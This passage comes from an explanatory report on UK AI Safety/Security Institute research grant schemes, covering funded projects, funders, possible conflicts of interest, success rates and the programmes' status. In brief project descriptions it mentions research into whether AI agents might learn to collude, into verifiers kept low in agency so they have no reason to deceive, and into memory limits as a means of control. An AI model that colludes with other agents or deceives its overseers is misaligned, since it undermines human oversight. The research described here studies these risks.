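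It announced them on 3 April 2025, a month after it had opened the Challenge Fund. The original plan was to award the money in February, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI named every project, its leaders and their organisations, though not the size of each grant. Four of the projects give an idea of the range:

- **AI agents on computers:** Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford are studying the safety of agents that operate a computer's own software, including how to test and certify them.
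- **Learning from accidents:** Carl Macrae at Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them.
- **AI in hospitals:** Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree, a health technology company, leads a project on how to introduce language models into clinical work and oversee them.
- **Hard choices:** Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, both at Oxford, are working on how AI should decide between options when neither is better and they are not equally good either. Chang calls this relation "parity".

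A few teams had members overseas. McGill University and the AI institute Mila, both in Montreal, are partners in an Oxford project on the reliability of information, and Queensland University of Technology is a partner in a project to stop AI from working out where someone took a photograph. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries.

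AISI announced the list seven weeks after ministers had ruled out bias as a subject for the Institute, and none of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination. But AISI did choose projects on disinformation, privacy and the effects of automation on workers. Applicants had submitted these proposals before the Institute changed its name, so the list is better evidence of what AISI was still willing to fund than of what it would have asked for by the time of the announcement.

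Twenty grants of up to £200,000 total at most £4 million, less than half of what the government had announced in Seoul. Granted AI, a commercial directory of grants, also puts the first phase at £4 million. The rest of the announced money was presumably for the larger projects that AISI planned to fund later. There is little sign of that second phase. By June 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed the application window as closed and mentioned no further round.

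### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. *The Alignment Project*, a page on the UK government's grants website, described the scheme as a £15 million global fund, three times the size of the Challenge Fund. Teams could ask for up to £1 million, and AISI said it might award more in some cases. It also offered cloud computing, help from its own alignment researchers and, for teams with a commercial product in mind, possible investment from private funders.

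The first backers included the Canadian government's AI Safety Institute; CIFAR, a Canadian research charity; UKRI; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research for the British government; the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences; Amazon Web Services; and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and several others joined in February 2026. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the new partners added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. AISI did not break down the rest by funder.

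AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and invited 101 teams to write full proposals. It had planned to tell applicants the outcome by 19 November, and publicly announced 60 awards three months later, on 20 February 2026, although the teams may have heard sooner. The winning projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

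AISI published a full list of the winners and described three of the projects at some length.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to pick up bad habits from human writing. Another part proposes hypotheses, which a separate verifier checks. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own goals, as possible, and hopes that it would then have no reason to deceive anyone.

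The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs involved. They are also studying memory. A developer can deliberately make an AI system forget things, which an employer cannot do with an employee, and this may offer new ways to control the system. For example, a system that forgot each conversation would be less able to carry out a plan across several of them.

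Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make training more predictable. During training, an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts a model's weights step by step. Many sets of weights usually do well on the training task, and it is hard to predict which one the optimiser will reach. This matters for alignment because two models could do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, whose results are designed to follow a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli will test it on larger models and try to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

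All three are speculative by the standard of DSIT's "tangible security solutions". But ministers made the same economic case for the Alignment Project as for the Challenge Fund. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research addressed it directly.

#### Funders, advisers and independence

DSIT alone paid for the Challenge Fund, but the Alignment Project received money from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which creates a possible conflict of interest. These companies develop the kind of AI that the research is supposed to make safe, and they could benefit if it favoured methods that suited their products or avoided embarrassing findings. Their money also helped AISI fund many more projects than it could have with a £5 million scheme. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued that the field needs independent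 teams to test different assumptions. There is no evidence that any company influenced the awards. AISI said that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

Bengio's position is more awkward because he sits on the project's expert advisory board and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won a grant. According to the AISI website, the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing grantees. A leading alignment researcher's organisation would also be a strong candidate under almost any process. But AISI featured LawZero first in its announcement without explaining how it had dealt with the connection.

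### How the schemes compare

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Applications closed | 26 November 2024 | 1 August 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| Total | Up to £8.5 million announced; at most £4 million in the 20 grants | £5 million | £15 million at launch; £27 million by February 2026 |
| Maximum grant | £200,000 | £200,000 | £1 million, or more in some cases |
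| Subject | Protecting society and infrastructure from the risks of widespread AI use | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience | Alignment and control |
| Who could apply | UK-based universities, businesses and non-profits, with partners abroad | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
| Funders | UK government | UK government | Governments, companies, philanthropies and private investors |
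| Applications | More than 300 | More than 100 by June 2025 | More than 800 |
| Awards | 20 | Unknown | 60 |
| Grantees named | Yes | No list found | Yes |

The Challenge Fund overlapped with both of the others. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute asked for work on control and alignment, two of the Challenge Fund's four areas. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the project's areas. The three American and Canadian teams described above could have applied to the Challenge Fund, but for no more than £200,000 each. From August 2025, a team with a proposal on alignment had little need for the smaller Challenge Fund.

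On societal resilience, the Challenge Fund overlapped with the Systemic Safety Grants. Several of the Systemic Safety projects deal with overreliance on AI or with how AI agents behave towards one another. One, at Edinburgh, is about competition and cooperation in games, and whether agents might learn to collude without anyone intending it. This is close to the Challenge Fund's concern about trading agents in financial markets. None of the 20 project titles mentions emotional dependence on chatbots, another of the Challenge Fund's topics.

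Safeguards against misuse are therefore the area where the Challenge Fund mattered most. Neither of the other schemes made them a main subject, although a few systemic projects, such as the Oxford work on computer-using agents, come close. If AISI gave few Challenge Fund grants for safeguards, its funding of outside research would have a real gap, but nobody outside AISI can check this without a list of the grants.

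The success rates of the other schemes are also a rough guide to how hard the grants were to win. At most one application in 15 succeeded in the Systemic Safety Grants, and at most one in 13 in the Alignment Project. If AISI had accepted about 7 per cent of a hundred Challenge Fund applications, it would have made seven grants, worth £1.4 million at most. At that rate, it would have needed about 350 applications to spend the full £5 million, even if every grant were the maximum size. So probably either Challenge Fund grants were easier to win, many applications arrived in the last eight weeks, or AISI spent much less than £5 million. The first is quite plausible, because a hundred applications for £125,000 each would come to £12.5 million, only two and a half times the money available.

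The schemes also differed in the share of applicants they rejected at each stage. In the Systemic Safety Grants, about one in four applications reached the shortlist, and about one in four of those won a grant. In the Alignment Project, only one in eight passed the first stage, but three in five of those won a grant. The Challenge Fund had the same two-stage design as the Alignment Project. If its success rates were similar, most teams failed at the expression of interest, and those that got a sponsor had a good chance of winning a grant.

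The fund's design may also help to explain why AISI has not published a list of awards. The other two schemes each had a six-week call and a single set of winners to announce. The Challenge Fund accepted applications for five months, and AISI aimed to decide on each within about ten weeks, so it would have made any awards one by one between spring and autumn, with no obvious day to announce them. But AISI could easily have published a list at the end.

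### Where the grants stand

All three schemes are closed to applications. When AISI announced the 60 alignment awards in February 2026, it said that a second round would open that summer. The round did not open, and by August AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason for the change, but a shortage of money may explain it. In February AISI and the government described the £27 million as available for alignment research, which suggested that some was left for a second round. By August AISI said the whole sum had been awarded in the first round, to "over 60" projects. If the later account is right, the average grant was somewhat under £450,000 and a second round would have needed new pledges. The government moved AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July,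 which could have delayed any new scheme, but no published source links the move to the change.

No newer AISI call was known as of early December 2026. AISI directs researchers to its *Grants* page for future programmes. It has not said whether those would cover safeguards and societal resilience, as the Challenge Fund did, or whether "academic" would exclude the non-profits that could apply to all three earlier schemes.
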